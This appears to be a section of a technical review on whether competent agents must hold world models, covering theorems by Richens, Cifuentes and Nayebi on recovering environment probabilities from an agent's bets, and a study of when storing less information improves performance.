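Virgo and colleagues proved a version of the good regulator theorem for agents that sense only part of their surroundings. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from new sensory input. This result applies to every good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial, and the model is part of an interpretation that the observer may choose to adopt. R leaves less room for interpretation, because the recordings determine its value once the experimenter has listed the concepts.

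### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion by requiring the agent to pursue many different goals, given to it as instructions, including goals that consist of a sequence of steps. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and distinguish it from a representation of the current state alone.

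The world in their theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state exactly and acts deterministically. Its competence depends on two numbers. The depth n is the greatest number of successive sub-goals it can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate, measured relative to the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, it must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P with an error of at most

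√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter tells the agent to push it ten times but, before pushing, to use its first action to bet on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times. The experimenter repeats the instruction with different values of k. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 2 and switches to "at most k" at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. A door that opens 32% of the time would produce the same switch with ten pushes, but with 100 pushes the switches come at k = 30 and k = 32, so the agent's choices distinguish the two doors.

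For a door with a 30% chance of opening and an agent with no failures, the theorem limits the error to about 0.20 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. For an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit at depth 101 is still only 0.09. But for a rare transition, with a probability of 1%, the limit at depth 101 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the transition is possible.

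Richens and colleagues also showed that their result depends on sequences of steps. They proved that if an agent is optimal only at reaching goals on the very next step, its policy places no limits on any individual transition probability. This is compatible with the result of Harwood and colleagues, which also holds for a single step if the agent might start in any state. Knowing that button A is at least as good as button B is information about the world, but either button could still have any probability of working.

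Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in that world, with longer records for some agents than for others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

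R would be zero in every one of these experiments, because the agents see the full state. An agent's policy can therefore determine an accurate world model even when its R is zero. An agent can also have a high R without such a policy, since a high R requires only good records of what is currently out of sight.

The theorem does not show that evolved block-catchers have world models. A Markov brain of the kind used to study R pursues one fixed goal, so an experimenter can't give it a series of either-or goals, and it doesn't see the full state of its environment. Richens and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Brooks's view that agents can do without models, but they also say that it doesn't show whether an agent uses the model, for instance to plan. The theorem implies that the policy of any agent it covers contains information about the environment, but this information need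 not take the form of the explicit representations that Brooks opposed.

### Hidden states and forced bets

Richens and colleagues left open the case of agents that can't see everything. Cifuentes extended their theorem to partially observed worlds and to agents that act at random, provided δ is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which seems paradoxical.

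This is because the goals refer to hidden states that the agent may never be able to identify. The agent's knowledge of the world affects only its opening bet. After that, because there is no time limit, it can achieve the best possible result by moving at random until it has made the required number of attempts. It can achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not always need to know the underlying world, and that a time penalty might make the theorem false. So partial observation alone doesn't force an agent to keep track of the current state.

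*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from predictions about observations, which brings its theory much closer to R. A "test" is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "if the agent stands still for three steps, the left sensor will come on". The agent sees its history and bets for or against the result. The environment then carries out the actions.

Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the result has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, and it wins half the time on average. An agent that distinguishes them wins 90% of the time. The forgetful agent therefore loses 44% of the achievable success rate. Nayebi's general formula for the minimum loss is

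q × 2γ/(1 + 2γ),

where γ is how far the probabilities are from one half, here 0.4, and q is how often the evaluation contains such a pair and the memory fails to distinguish it. In the example q is 1. As γ approaches one half, the loss approaches 50%, as in the case of the two blocks with one move left.

This is the argument from ambiguity in a form that allows for randomness and occasional mistakes. It also rules out the strategy Nolfi described, in which the agent moves to get a better view, because the evaluation determines which histories the agent faces and prescribes its actions in each test. Under these conditions, an agent with few losses must have internal states that add information to its current observation, so R is positive if the experimenter's list for E includes what the bets are about. In ordinary block-catching, the agent chooses its own movements, so it has some control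 over which ambiguous situations arise.

The agent may still need to know only a little. The best choice in a bet at even odds depends only on whether the result is more likely than not, so an agent that rates it at 60% bets the same way as one that rates it at 90%. Nayebi proved that even an optimal agent's choices in such bets can't in general reveal the probabilities themselves. To recover them, one can let the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary those odds until it switches. An agent therefore needs only the distinctions its tests require, and theorems of this kind can't show that it makes any others.

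### When less information pays

An agent can also store more information and do worse, if it stores the wrong information. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, worked through every case in a world with four equally likely states. Their states are pairs of bits, which could stand for a block's size and direction. Suppose the sensors are blank and the agent has to report the size:

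| What the memory distinguishes | R | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small from large | 1 bit | 100% |
| Left from right, and small from large only if the block is moving right | 1.5 bits | 75% |
| All four combinations | 2 bits | 100% |

The memory with 1.5 bits identifies right-moving blocks completely but treats all left-moving ones alike, so the agent has to guess their size.

Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, which gives 105 pairs of possible memories. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues compared each pair on three yes-or-no tasks and on every combination of those tasks, choosing the best response rule each time, for a total of 735 comparisons. The memory with more information scored higher in 296 comparisons and lower in 60. In another 211, the memories held different amounts of information but scored equally. In the remaining 168, they held the same amount.

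These shares depend on the choice of tasks and can't be applied to evolved brains. But they show how R and performance can be related even though agents with higher R don't always perform better, as in the moderate correlation across evolved Markov brains.

Forgetting is never an advantage in itself in this model. If one memory keeps every distinction that another makes and adds more, an agent can ignore the additions and perform at least as well. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues found that the finer memory did better in 90 of the 135 comparisons of this kind on single tasks and equally well in the other 45. Forgetting can help if agents are penalized for each bit they store. For an agent that only has to report a block's size, remembering the direction as well doubles R from 1 bit to 2 without improving its accuracy, so with any penalty per bit, the agent with the lower R scores higher.
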